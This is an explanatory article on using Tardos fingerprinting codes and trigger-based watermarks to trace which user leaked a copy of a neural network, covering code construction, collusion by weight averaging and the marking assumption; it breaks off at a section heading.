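# Tardos fingerprinting codes for tracing which user leaked a neural network copy

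## The problem of tracing a leaked model copy

Tardos fingerprinting codes are randomised lists of symbols that help the distributor of a digital product find out which customer leaked it. Tardos (2003) devised them in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* for marking digital data of any kind, and researchers began to use them on neural networks twenty years later. The owner trains each customer's copy of the network to give its own list of answers to the same secret test inputs, and these answers are the symbols of the code. When the owner finds a leaked network, they compare its answers with each customer's list.

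In a typical case, a company trains a classifier, a network that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed number q of classes. It gives a separate copy to each of n known users under a licence that forbids them to pass it on. Later, a new online service lets anyone submit a photograph and get a class back, and its results closely resemble those of the company's classifier. The company wants to know whether the service runs on one of its copies and, if so, whose. It cannot identify the user by submitting ordinary photographs, because all the copies classify them in nearly the same way.

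Much of the research concerns a variant of this case called federated learning, in which several participants, such as hospitals, train one network together without showing each other their data. A central server sends the current network to the participants, who train it further on their own data and return only the changes. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) points out that every participant therefore holds working copies from many stages of the training and could leak any of them.

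### How a copy carries a mark

The owner makes copies distinguishable by planting odd behaviour in them. Before distribution, the owner picks some inputs that no ordinary user would submit, such as squares of random noise, and gives each an arbitrary label, such as 7 for one square and 3 for another. These inputs are called triggers. During training, the owner mixes the labelled triggers with the real examples and corrects the network's errors on both. This adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, until the network gives the correct class for real images and the planted label for triggers. Nothing about the noise suggests its label, so the network can only memorise the pair. A network that never trained on the pair has roughly a one in q chance of giving the planted label, where q is the number of possible labels. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors,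 hidden misbehaviour that a chosen input sets off.

A network can memorise triggers with little loss of accuracy on its real task. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, taught 1,000 noise triggers to a small network that reads handwritten digits, going through the whole trigger set after every 100 batches of real examples. Accuracy on real digits fell from 97.64 to 97.52 percent. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Merkle-Sign*, found a much lower capacity. They added random-pattern marks one at a time to networks that had already finished training, and counted how many fitted before the error rate on the real task doubled. A small network for the same digits held 13, and the much larger ResNet-50 held 411. Much of the gap is probably due to when the marks were added, since a network that learns triggers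 and digits together can accommodate both, but the two experiments also used different networks and training settings.

Triggers allow black-box checking, in which the owner sends queries to the suspect model and looks only at the answers. White-box checking requires the model's weights. For example, *DeepMarks*, by Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, writes a different binary code for each user into the weights of a chosen layer. It does this by adding a penalty during a last round of training that pulls the weights towards that user's pattern. Anyone with the weights and the owner's secret keys can read the code. Weights can hold far longer marks than answers can, and white-box checks tend to be more reliable.

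A person who runs a stolen network behind a paid interface has no reason to hand over the weights. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) therefore put both a black-box mark and a white-box mark into every copy. Black-box evidence against one user would give the owner grounds to demand the weights, and the white-box mark would then expose anyone else involved. However, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) argue in *BlackCATT* that the owner cannot assume the weights will ever become available, so the black-box evidence has to identify a user on its own.

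### Marks that serve other purposes

Most work on watermarking neural networks has aimed to prove ownership, so the owner puts the same mark in every copy. The mark can show that a suspect model came from the owner, but not which user's copy it came from. Chen and colleagues call this shared mark a "watermark" and a mark unique to each copy a "fingerprint".

The word "fingerprint" has two meanings. In coding theory, including the name of Tardos's codes, it means something the distributor deliberately puts into a copy. In writing on the ownership of neural networks, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note, it usually means a property that a trained network already has, such as which altered images fool it. An owner can record such a property and look for it in a suspect network, but this cannot show which user leaked the network if they all received the same one.

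Watermarks on generated text are used to trace the text rather than a leaked copy of the network. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, consider a provider who keeps the language model and lets users see only its output. A secret key influences the choice of words, so the provider can trace messages from a romance scam, for example, to the account that generated them. The paper also uses fingerprinting codes to handle cases where several users combine their texts, so some of the mathematics also applies to tracing leaked networks.

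### Separate triggers for each user

The obvious way to mark copies is to give every user a private set of triggers. Li and colleagues did this for federated learning. The central server generates a surveillance key for each participant, which it keeps secret, and embeds it in every version of the network it sends them. For black-box use, each key is converted into a few triggers with their labels, five per participant in their experiments. If a version turns up for sale, the server tests it with each key and identifies the leaker by the key that gets a response.

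If each user's copy has its own set of triggers, the owner must test a leaked copy against each set separately. With ten classes, an unrelated network gives the planted label on one trigger with probability about 1/10, and on all six triggers in a set with probability about one in a million. Testing a hundred users with six triggers each takes 600 queries, whereas triggers shared by all users reduced the average to 18 in the 2023 tests by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González. An owner with separate sets could use fewer queries by ruling out each user at the first wrong answer, but each innocent user still requires at least one query. This rule would also clear a guilty user who had retrained the copy a little, because retraining damages some of the memorised labels. Storage also grows with the number of users. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection and sketches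 an alternative in which all users share one trigger set and the owner computes the labels from each user's secret key.

If the same set of triggers is used for all users, each answer gives evidence about every user. Two triggers with ten possible labels each are enough, in principle, to give each of 100 users a different pair of labels.

The other, worse weakness of separate triggers is that two users can weaken them by averaging their copies. Copies that started from the same network have corresponding weights, so averaging each pair of weights produces a third network that still works. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this with 20 participants, each of whose copies had its own triggers, using a VGG16-type network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaging two copies kept the accuracy on photographs high but drastically lowered the accuracy on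 the triggers, more than any other modification in the comparison. This is probably because only one of the two copies had learned a given trigger, and averaging diluted what it had learned. The attack needs no training data and very little computation, and one person can carry it out alone by signing up as two users.

Common triggers do not solve this problem by themselves, and in larger networks averaging can ruin them too. But they let the owner use a code, which is a rule for assigning labels so that the merged model's answers can still be traced to at least one of the people who merged their copies. This works if the model mostly answers with labels assigned to those people. Tardos's rule also works without the owner knowing how they merged the copies.

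### Why the owner wants few queries

The owner has to pay for queries if the suspect service charges for them, but detection is a bigger problem. A run of noise images looks nothing like normal traffic, and an operator who notices it may start to block or ignore such inputs.

A trigger also stops being useful once an adversary has seen it. Li and colleagues describe a "spoil attack", in which someone who learns the triggers during one investigation retrains the network to give random labels on them and then sells the result. The retraining took about a third of a second on ResNet-50. In networks that carried the marks of 50 to 200 contributors, all made from random patterns, spoiling one contributor's mark also disabled between 34 and 41 percent of the others. When the triggers came from a purpose-built generator and resembled one another less, at least 98 percent of the remaining marks survived.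 Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González observe in the 2023 paper that an operator could also avoid retraining by passing any known trigger to a different, legitimately obtained classifier and returning that classifier's answer.

A prudent owner therefore submits one trigger at a time, stops once there is enough evidence, and keeps the rest for later leaks. Separate sets have an advantage in this one respect, because a shared trigger can't be used again for any user once it is exposed.

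### False accusations and misses

The owner can make two kinds of error. A false accusation is one against a user who had no part in the leak. It can happen when the owner blames the wrong person for a real leak, or when the suspect model never came from any of the copies. A miss occurs when the owner accuses none of the people responsible. Catching one of them is enough to avoid a miss, and no code can guarantee catching more in general because, as Cohen and colleagues remark, a group can always leak one member's copy unaltered, and nothing in that copy points to the others.

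Owners have good reason to keep the rate of false accusations far below the rate of misses. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues argue in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (2006) that unless false accusations are extremely rare, every accusation becomes dubious and the whole system unworkable. False accusations are harder to avoid when there are many users. If each innocent user has a chance ε of being accused, the chance that at least one innocent user among n users is accused is at most n times ε. With 10,000 users, an ε of one in a thousand would allow about ten false accusations on average in a single investigation, where there may be only one true leaker.

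*Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, by Blayer and Tassa, gives an example with a million users. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent person below one in a thousand, the distributor must set ε, the chance of accusing a particular innocent user, to one in a billion. The example allows a miss rate of three quarters, which is tolerable because pirates tend to leak repeatedly. If each leak has a one in four chance of detection, the distributor catches somebody at the fourth leak on average.

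That reasoning suits films better than classifiers. A film pirate has a new release to copy every few weeks, but a user may leak a classifier only once, so the owner may get no second chance to catch them. In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González therefore aimed for a much lower miss rate, one in a thousand, and set ε at one in a million. They add that even a miss rate of one half would deter leaks somewhat, since a leaker would still face an even chance of exposure.

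### From pay television to neural networks

Research on tracing leaks began with *Tracing traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994), which deals with pay-television broadcasters who encrypt their programmes and give decryption keys to paying customers. If each customer's decoder holds a different selection of keys, a broadcaster who seizes a pirate decoder can work out whose keys went into it. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) addresses marking the content itself, such as software, documents, music and video, where customers can compare their copies, find the places that differ and alter the marks there. For large numbers of users, the length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders it must withstand. Tardos reduced this to the square in 2003, so doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long instead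 of sixteen. He also proved that no code could improve on his length by more than a constant factor.

Tardos's codes had two symbols, but later researchers extended them to any number. This suits a classifier with q classes, because each trigger can be labeled with any of the q classes. By 2019, Chen and colleagues had used an older family of codes against collusion in the white-box setting. Those codes depend on knowing how the colluders combine their marks. Averaging models has a simple effect on their weights, but its effect on their answers to triggers is hard to predict. For that reason, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used Tardos codes in 2023 in the first black-box tracing scheme for neural networks that took collusion into account.

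## How trigger labels are assigned to users

The owner settles every label before training the first copy, and does so almost entirely by chance. The list of labels for one user is that user's codeword, and all the codewords together form the codebook. The 2023 scheme of Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, for m triggers, n users and q possible labels, works as follows:

1. For the first trigger, draw a bias vector at random. This is a list of q probabilities, one for each label, that add up to one.
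2. Draw a label for each user independently, using the probabilities in the bias vector.
3. Do the same for every other trigger, with a fresh bias vector each time.
4. Store the codebook and the bias vectors, and keep both secret.
5. Train each user's copy on the real task and on the triggers, labelled according to that user's codeword.

For each trigger, the owner generates a bias vector, which sets the probability of each of the q possible labels, and uses it to draw one label at random for each user. If another customer signs up later, the owner can draw a new codeword from the same bias vectors without changing the copies already in circulation.

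All copies start training from the same initial weights. In the 2023 experiments, tracing failed when the starting weights differed, most likely because the copies memorised their labels through internal features too different to survive merging.

### An example with five users

The table below gives an invented example with five users, four triggers and three labels. The first three rows are the bias vectors, and the rest are codewords the owner might draw from them.

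| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | Trigger 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "horse" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| User A | cat | horse | dog | dog |
| User B | cat | horse | horse | horse |
| User C | dog | horse | cat | dog |
| User D | cat | dog | horse | dog |
| User E | cat | horse | dog | horse |

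If a suspect model outputs "cat" on trigger 1, the owner learns little, because four of the five users have that label. An output of "dog" would point to user C. The accusation score therefore gives more weight to a match on a rare label.

Suppose C and D merge their copies, and the merged model answers cat, horse, cat, dog. Each answer is a label that C or D holds. C matches three of the four answers and D matches two, but A, who had no part in the leak, also matches three. Four triggers are far too few to distinguish leakers from innocent users who match by chance. *BlackCATT* uses 250 triggers in most of its experiments.

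### Tardos's two-label code

The only real design choice in the procedure is how to draw the bias vectors. Tardos's original code has two labels, 0 and 1, so a single number p, the probability of label 1, describes the whole vector. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2018) sets out his method as an algorithm. The owner picks an angle r uniformly at random between 0 and π/2, excluding a small interval at each end, and sets p = sin² r.

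The squared sine changes slowly near both ends of that range, so many different angles give a p close to 0 or 1. Without the omitted strips, the resulting probability density is

f(p) = 1 / (π√(p(1−p))).

About 41 percent of the values of p drawn from this density lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent if p were uniform. One label is therefore clearly more common than the other on most triggers, and on many triggers nearly all users have the same label.

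The omitted strips keep p between a cutoff τ and 1 − τ. Without this limit, a single coincidence could outweigh all the other evidence, because the score for matching on label 1 grows without bound as p approaches zero. *Systematic Generation of Tardos's Fingerprint Codes* (Kuribayashi and Morii, 2010) reports that Tardos set τ to 1/(300c) for a code that must withstand c colluders. For six colluders, τ is 1/1,800, or about 0.0006. With this cutoff, the π in the density becomes π − 4 arcsin√τ, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

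The owner has to keep the values of p for as long as they may want to trace a leak, because the score depends on them. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues (2006), in *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, regarded the extra memory as a practical drawback and replaced the continuous density with a small set of allowed values. The extra memory hardly matters for a classifier, since a thousand triggers with ten labels each require 10,000 probabilities, which take up less than 100 kilobytes.

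### More than two labels

To handle any number of labels, Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, draw the bias vector from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its density is proportional to

p₁^(κ−1) × p₂^(κ−1) × … × p_q^(κ−1),

where p₁ to p_q are the probabilities of the q labels and κ is a positive number called the concentration. The cutoff again requires each probability to be at least τ, so none can exceed 1 − (q−1)τ. With two labels and κ = 1/2, this is Tardos's density again.

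If κ is below 1, the density rises as any probability approaches zero, so most bias vectors are lopsided. At κ = 1, all vectors are equally likely, and when κ is large, nearly uniform vectors are the most likely. On average, each label has probability 1/q for any κ.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González compared κ = 1/q, which is 0.1 for their ten-class network, with κ = 100. The table shows the effect of these two settings and of κ = 0.5, the value in *BlackCATT*, with ten labels and no cutoff. The figures follow from the Dirichlet distribution.

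| | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one label's probability | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Triggers on which one label has a probability above one half | 77% | 15% | practically none |
| Chance that two given users hold the same label | 55% | 25% | 10.1% |
| Chance that three given users hold the same label | 39% | 9% | 1.0% |

A typical vector at κ = 0.1 might give one label a probability of 0.7, another 0.2, and split the remaining 0.1 very unevenly among the other eight. On average, six of the ten labels each have a probability below 0.01. At κ = 100, almost every label has a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, and the codebook is hard to distinguish from one whose labels are drawn uniformly at random.

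*Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Škorić and Oosterwijk, 2012) recommends κ = 1/q. This value keeps the colluders' expected total score positive however they combine their labels, provided that the merged model outputs only labels they hold. The proof, which ignores the cutoff, covers κ from 1/(2(q−1)) to 1/2. For ten labels, that range is about 0.06 to 0.5, far below κ = 100. Such a high value works well against colluders whose merged model tends to output the label most of them hold, but it can fail if the model favours the label fewest of them hold. *BlackCATT* returned to κ = 0.5 after κ = 100 led to false accusations in some tests.

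The symmetric density treats all labels as interchangeable, which may not suit a neural network. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González point out that some classes may be more likely outputs than others, depending on the kind of trigger. A code that accounted for this might perform better, but the owner would first have to learn how merged networks behave.

### Choosing the cutoff

For more than two labels, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González take the cutoff from the formula

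τ = c0^(−2/(1+κ)),

where c0 is the largest number of colluders that the code is designed to resist. With c0 = 6 and κ = 0.1, the exponent is −2/1.1, or about −1.82. Six to the power of 1.82 is about 26, so τ is roughly 1/26, or 0.038.

The exponent keeps the code short by balancing two correction terms that add to the number of triggers required in the proof in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*. One term is proportional to c0·τ^(1/2+κ) and shrinks as the cutoff τ gets smaller, while the other is proportional to 1/(c0·√τ) and grows. The formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate as c0 increases. For three or more labels, this part of the proof assumes that κ is strictly between 1/q and 1/2, so the recommended κ = 1/q is just outside this range. The proof concerns large coalitions and does not determine the constant that should multiply the power of c0.

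For small coalitions, the formula can give cutoffs that are too large to use. With ten labels and κ = 0.1, it gives 0.28 for two colluders and 0.14 for three. Neither is possible, because ten probabilities of at least 0.14 would add up to more than one.

The published cutoff of τ = 0.038 is possible, but it changes the code a good deal. Each of the ten labels must have a probability of at least 0.038, so no label can have more than about 0.65. Two users then have at most a 44 percent chance of sharing a label, even on the most lopsided trigger, whereas without the cutoff the average over all triggers is 55 percent. The cutoff therefore removes much of the lopsidedness that the low κ was meant to produce. It also makes the bias vectors awkward to generate. The simplest method is to draw from the full Dirichlet distribution and discard any vector with a probability below τ, but with these settings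 fewer than one draw in ten million would survive. At κ = 100 the same cutoff has practically no effect, since the probabilities almost never fall that low.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González say the owner can omit the cutoff when there are three or more labels, and they kept it only so that the published error bounds would still apply. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues instead set the cutoff by the number of classes, using 0.01 for ten classes and 0.001 for a hundred. With their κ of 0.5, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.01 for about 32 colluders, although most of their experiments had only 20 users.

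### Why the bias varies between triggers

Three colluders can defeat a two-label code that uses the simpler scheme of giving both labels the same probability on every trigger. Suppose that whenever the colluders disagree, their merged model gives the label that only one of them holds. All three hold the same label on a quarter of the triggers, and there the model has to give that label. On the other three quarters, each colluder has a one in three chance of being the one whose label the model gives. Each colluder therefore matches the model's answer on 1/4 + 1/4, or half, of the triggers, and so does an innocent user. If the owner compares the users' codewords with the answers one user at a time, no number of triggers will expose the colluders.

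The same trick fails if one label has probability 0.9. The three colluders then hold the same label on 73 percent of the triggers, so they have far fewer chances to mislead the owner. Each colluder's labels match 82 percent of the answers, while an innocent user's labels match only about 70 percent.

A fixed bias of 0.9 wouldn't solve the problem, because for any single bias, a large enough coalition can choose its answers in a way that hides its members. The same strategy exposes them at other biases, so Tardos draws a new bias for each trigger, covering the whole range from very lopsided to even.

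With ten labels there is less need for lopsided vectors, at least against small coalitions. If all labels are equally likely, an innocent user matches one answer in ten on average. As long as the merged model gives only labels that the colluders hold, each answer matches at least one colluder, so the members of a coalition of six match at least one answer in six on average. Only a coalition of more than ten could average fewer matches than innocent users. Uniform labels also make it easier to catch someone who leaks alone, since any two users have different labels on 90 percent of the triggers, compared with 45 percent at κ = 0.1 without a cutoff. An owner who expects at most a few colluders therefore has some reason to choose a high κ, while a low κ protects against larger groups and unanticipated merging methods.

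### Why the codebook and biases stay secret

*Worst Case Attacks Against Binary Probabilistic Traitor Tracing Codes* treats both the codebook and the biases as secrets. If colluders knew the biases, they could always choose whichever of their labels is most common among users. In the five-user example, C and D would make their model answer "cat" on trigger 1, a label three innocent users also have, rather than "dog", which would expose C.

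It would be worse if the colluders knew another user's codeword. Whenever one of them had the same label as that user, they could answer with that label and so build up evidence against an innocent person.

Colluders can do this deliberately only if they also know the triggers. Colluders who only average the weights of their copies cannot control how the resulting model answers noise images they don't know. Secret biases therefore matter most after triggers have leaked, for example because the operator of a suspect service recorded the owner's queries in an earlier investigation.

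### Codes built for one way of merging

If the owner knows exactly how colluders will combine their marks, a carefully designed codebook can do better than a random one. *DeepMarks*, by Chen and colleagues, uses a balanced incomplete block design, which arranges v items into groups of k so that every pair of items occurs together in exactly one group. Each user corresponds to one group and has a codeword of v binary digits, with a 0 for every item in the group and a 1 for every other item.

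The worked example in *DeepMarks* has seven users and seven-digit codewords. User 6 has 1100110 and user 7 has 1110001. *DeepMarks* writes each 1 into the weights as +1 and each 0 as −1, so averaging the two copies gives +1 where both have a 1, −1 where both have a 0, and 0 where they differ. The owner reads only values close to +1 as a 1 and gets 1100000. Users 6 and 7 are the only pair whose codewords have exactly these 1s in common, so the owner can identify both.

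The general design supports v(v−1)/(k(k−1)) users and can identify up to k−1 colluders. Chen and colleagues tested a version with 31 users and 31-digit codewords, designed for up to five colluders. They simulated 10,000 coalitions of each size. With up to five colluders, the code identified every member and accused no innocent user. With larger coalitions, the detection rate eventually fell to about 19 percent, and false accusations appeared. Within its limit, the design gives a stronger result than a Tardos code, which is only guaranteed to catch at least one colluder, with a small chance of error.

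The method works only if averaging turns every disagreement into a 0, but this need not happen with answers to triggers. Suppose the owner used the seven-digit codewords as labels for seven triggers, and users 6 and 7 merged their copies. Their codewords differ on four triggers, so even if the merged model always gave a label that one of them holds, it could produce 16 sets of answers. One set would identify both users, and two would each match one user's codeword. The other 13 fit no user or pair of users in the codebook, so the owner could not decode them. With a Tardos code, the owner can compute a score for every user from any set of answers.

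## What users who pool their copies can do to the labels

A Tardos code can trace a merged model only if the model's outputs still depend on the labels of the users who merged their copies. The theory limits what this coalition of users can do by assuming that, on every trigger, the merged model outputs a label that at least one member holds. Boneh and Shaw introduced this marking assumption for marked data, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González applied it to neural networks.

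Bun and colleagues express the rule for two symbols as a set of feasible codewords. A list of answers is feasible for a coalition if each answer appears in the same position in at least one member's codeword, which can be a different member for each position. In the earlier example with five users, C holds dog, horse, cat, dog and D holds cat, dog, horse, dog. They differ on three triggers and agree on the fourth, so they have 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 feasible lists out of the 81 possible with three labels. The list cat, horse, cat, dog is feasible, but the list cat, cat, cat, dog is not, because neither user has "cat" on trigger 2.

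### Four models of what a coalition may output

Some writers use "marking assumption" for a weaker rule that only requires the merged copy to keep a symbol that all members share. With more than two labels, this rule doesn't specify what may happen where members disagree. Škorić and colleagues distinguish four answers in their 2006 paper. The table applies them to a ten-class network and a trigger for which some members' copies have the label "cat" and the others have "dog".

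| Model | Answers the coalition may give |
|---|---|
| Restricted digit | "cat" or "dog" |
| Unreadable digit | "cat", "dog" or an unreadable answer |
| Arbitrary digit | any of the ten labels |
| General digit | any of the ten labels or an unreadable answer |

The restricted digit model is the marking assumption in its strict form, and codes for more than two labels usually rely on it.

With two labels, all four models are equivalent. If coalition members disagree, they hold both labels, so any label they output already belongs to one of them. If they erase the answer, the owner can fill in either label and get a result that the coalition could have produced.

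This argument fails for ten labels. Under the arbitrary digit model, a coalition that holds only "cat" and "dog" may output "horse", which matches innocent users but no coalition member. The owner also can't safely fill in an erased answer, because eight of the ten labels would be wrong and the owner doesn't know which. A classification service normally returns one of its classes, so an erasure would be an error message or a refusal, for example when an operator blocks noise images.

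### Choosing among the labels

Within the marking assumption, a coalition still has to choose a label wherever its members disagree. Suppose that five users merge their copies, and that on one trigger three of them hold "cat" and two hold "dog". The standard strategies give these answers:

| Strategy | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random member, or interleaving | Pick a member at random and give that member's label | "cat" with probability 3/5, "dog" with probability 2/5 |
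| Majority | Give the label that most members hold | "cat" |
| Minority | Give the label that the fewest members hold, but at least one does | "dog" |
| Coin flip | Choose with equal probability among the labels held | "cat" or "dog", each with probability 1/2 |

If all five held "horse", every strategy would give "horse".

The owner draws the codebook before the colluders decide how to merge their copies, and cannot tell from the answers alone which strategy they chose. An answer of "dog" fits the minority, random-member and coin-flip strategies, and only someone who already knew the five members could tell that most of them held "cat". Škorić and colleagues therefore require both error limits to hold for every strategy, including random ones. The limit on misses applies to coalitions of up to c0 members, the number the code is designed to resist.

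Protecting against every strategy makes the code much longer. Laarhoven's *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (2014) calculates the length that a two-label code needs when the owner judges each user separately. If the owner knows in advance that c colluders will use the majority strategy, the code needs about 3.14c × ln n positions for n users. It needs about 2.08c × ln n for the minority strategy and 2c² × ln n for the random-member strategy. With 20 colluders among 1,000 users, these lengths are roughly 430, 290 and 5,500 positions. The figures are only a rough guide because the formulas are limits for large numbers. An owner who identified the majority strategy only after seeing the answers would need about 1,500 positions, because they would not have chosen the labels with that strategy in mind.

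An owner who knew the strategy could often use shorter labels, as the related problem of group testing shows. In group testing, a laboratory pools samples from many people and tests each pool to find the few who are infected. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample, and the laboratory knows this rule before it designs the pools. Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, treats both problems with the same mathematics and finds that the required length often grows in proportion to c when the rule is known, but grows with c² when it is unknown.

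The worst strategy depends on the code and the size of the coalition. For very large coalitions it is the random-member strategy, and a code of length 2c² × ln n can withstand it and every other strategy. In *False Positive probabilities in q-ary Tardos codes*, Simone and Škorić (2012) compared five strategies for codes with more than two labels, using the rate of false accusations at a roughly fixed miss rate. In nearly all cases, the strongest was either the minority strategy or one that minimises the coalition mean, which is the expected sum of the members' scores per trigger. For Tardos's original two-label score, which ignores every answer of 0, Škorić and colleagues found that the code must be longest when the coalition outputs 1 whenever any member holds a 1.

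### From spliced films to averaged weights

The marking assumption is natural for a film with one symbol hidden in each scene. Colluders who cut between their copies take each scene, with its symbol, from one member. Comparing copies does not reveal the mark where the copies are identical. But colluders can also blend or blur the picture. Huang and Moulin, in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), call a limit on distortion a natural model for multimedia, although they use the marking assumption themselves.

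Colluders can do something similar to splicing with networks by keeping all their copies running and returning one copy's answer to each query. They can then follow any strategy in the table without knowing which queries are triggers. The majority and minority strategies run every copy on every query, while the random-member strategy needs only one copy per query. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely drops because the copies nearly always agree on them. The marking assumption holds exactly as long as each copy still gives its planted labels.

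Averaging the weights of the copies takes less computation than running them all, because the coalition then runs a single network, but that network may output a label that none of the copies outputs. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose that on one trigger, copy A gives "cat" 5, "horse" 4 and "dog" 0, while copy B gives "dog" 5, "horse" 4 and "cat" 0. If averaging the weights also averaged these scores, "horse" would win with 4 against 2.5 for each of the others, although neither copy outputs "horse".

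In a network with several layers, averaging the weights can change an answer that the copies agree on. Suppose the score for "cat" is the product of two weights in successive layers, and the score for "dog" is always 1. One copy has the weights 2 and 2, and the other has −2 and −2, so both give "cat" a score of 4 and answer "cat". The averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network gives "cat" a score of 0 and answers "dog". Copies that start from the same weights rarely differ this much.

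The network's real task can also cause unexpected labels. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that if the triggers resemble ordinary images, merging copies pulls the answers towards the correct class. For example, if one copy has learned to label a handwritten 4 as 7 and another has learned to label it as 2, the merged model may label it as 4. Noise images have no correct class, but they can also get unexpected labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues report that in more complex networks, the merged model's answers often have little relation to the original copies' answers.

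The marking violation rate measures the problem as the share of triggers on which the merged model outputs a label that no coalition member holds. The rate depends partly on coalition size, since a larger group usually holds more different labels. If all ten labels were equally likely and the merged model answered at random, it would violate the marking assumption on 81 percent of triggers for two colluders and 59 percent for five. A lower rate for a larger coalition therefore does not necessarily mean that its labels survived better.

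### What averaging did to audio watermarks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, compared averaging with the textbook strategies on sound recordings. They tested five systems in which one neural network hides a string of bits in a recording and another, the decoder, reads it back. Each user's copy contains a different string. The test used 300 ten-second recordings from 100 speakers and coalitions of two, three, five and eight users. The decoders read every copy correctly before the researchers averaged the sound waves. The researchers counted a tracing failure whenever the decoded string belonged to no coalition member.

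| System | Bits | Tracing failures, 2 copies | Tracing failures, 8 copies | Bits agreeing with the majority, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| WavMark | 16 | 96.7% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| TimbreWM | 10 | 87.7% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| VoiceMark | 16 | 93.7% | 98.7% | 61.9% |
| WMCodec | 16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 62.5% |

The last column leaves out positions where the coalition split evenly.

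The failure rates are weak evidence about Tardos codes because these systems look for an exact match with one user's string, whereas a Tardos code is designed to extract evidence from mixtures of users' strings. Two random 16-bit strings differ in eight places on average, so even a perfect mixture that takes each bit at random from one of two copies would match neither user 97.9 percent of the time.

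The individual bits are more informative. If the strings are random, the random-member strategy should agree with the majority of eight members on about 69 percent of the positions in the last column. TimbreWM matched the majority every time. AudioSeal and WavMark agreed with it more than 69 percent of the time, but not always, and VoiceMark and WMCodec agreed with it less often than that. In most of these systems, averaging therefore matched no standard strategy.

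VoiceMark also violated the marking assumption. Liu and colleagues mixed pairs of copies whose strings differed in only one bit, in varying proportions. In 299 of 300 trials, AudioSeal returned one of the two original strings. VoiceMark often returned neither when the proportions were nearly equal, so it must have changed bits that were the same in both copies. With only two symbols, such a change violates the assumption under all four models.

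The audio experiment is only indirectly comparable to classifiers. Its colluders averaged the marked recordings and left the owner's decoder intact, whereas colluders who average classifiers alter the network that produces the answers. The owner of the recordings could also see how confident the decoder was, which is not possible with a service that returns only a class. A simple confidence test rejected every averaged recording from the first three systems and most from the other two, while accepting about 95 percent of unmixed copies.

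### Catching someone and sparing the innocent

Only the guarantee of catching someone needs the marking assumption. The definition that Bun and colleagues use requires a code to identify a coalition member only if the answers are feasible, but it limits false accusations for any answers. Tardos's proof of that limit works even for infeasible answers, because the labels of innocent users had no influence on them.

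Protecting innocent users depends on keeping their codewords secret. In the audio study, attackers who knew the codewords of users outside the coalition adjusted the share of each copy in the mixture to imitate one of those codewords. When they mixed eight copies and chose the ten targets that looked easiest in each trial, they matched the target codeword in 92.3 percent of attempts on TimbreWM. They succeeded about 1 percent of the time on VoiceMark and WMCodec, where the response to mixing was less predictable. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that, for networks, the triggers must also be independent of the labels. Their own method adjusts the triggers during training, which may weaken that independence.

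Violations make it harder to catch any colluder, and enough of them make it impossible. With two labels, a violation can occur only where all colluders hold the same label. If they could change the label at every such position, they could output 0 everywhere, which would reveal nothing about their codewords. Bun and colleagues proved that a version of Tardos's code still works if violations affect up to 1 in 25 of the positions where all colluders hold the same label.

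The owner can make the code more tolerant of violations by adding padding. The owner adds 2d positions where every user has 0 and 2d where every user has 1 to a code of d positions, then shuffles them all. Colluders cannot distinguish the padding from real positions on which they happen to agree, so most of their violations fall on the padding. The longer code tolerates violations on 1 in 75 of all its positions. Erased answers do less damage than wrong ones because the owner can replace each erasure with a random bit, which is right half the time. A code can therefore tolerate nearly twice as large a share of erasures as of wrong answers.

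The networks tested so far exceed a limit of 1 in 75, or 1.3 percent. Even in the small digit classifier of Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, plain averaging caused violations on 4 to 6 percent of triggers. The proof also covers only two labels, whereas a ten-class network can give a wrong label on triggers where the members disagree. Accusations can still succeed at such rates because the other triggers still provide evidence, but the owner has to measure by experiment how often accusations succeed.

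## The accusation score for innocent and guilty users

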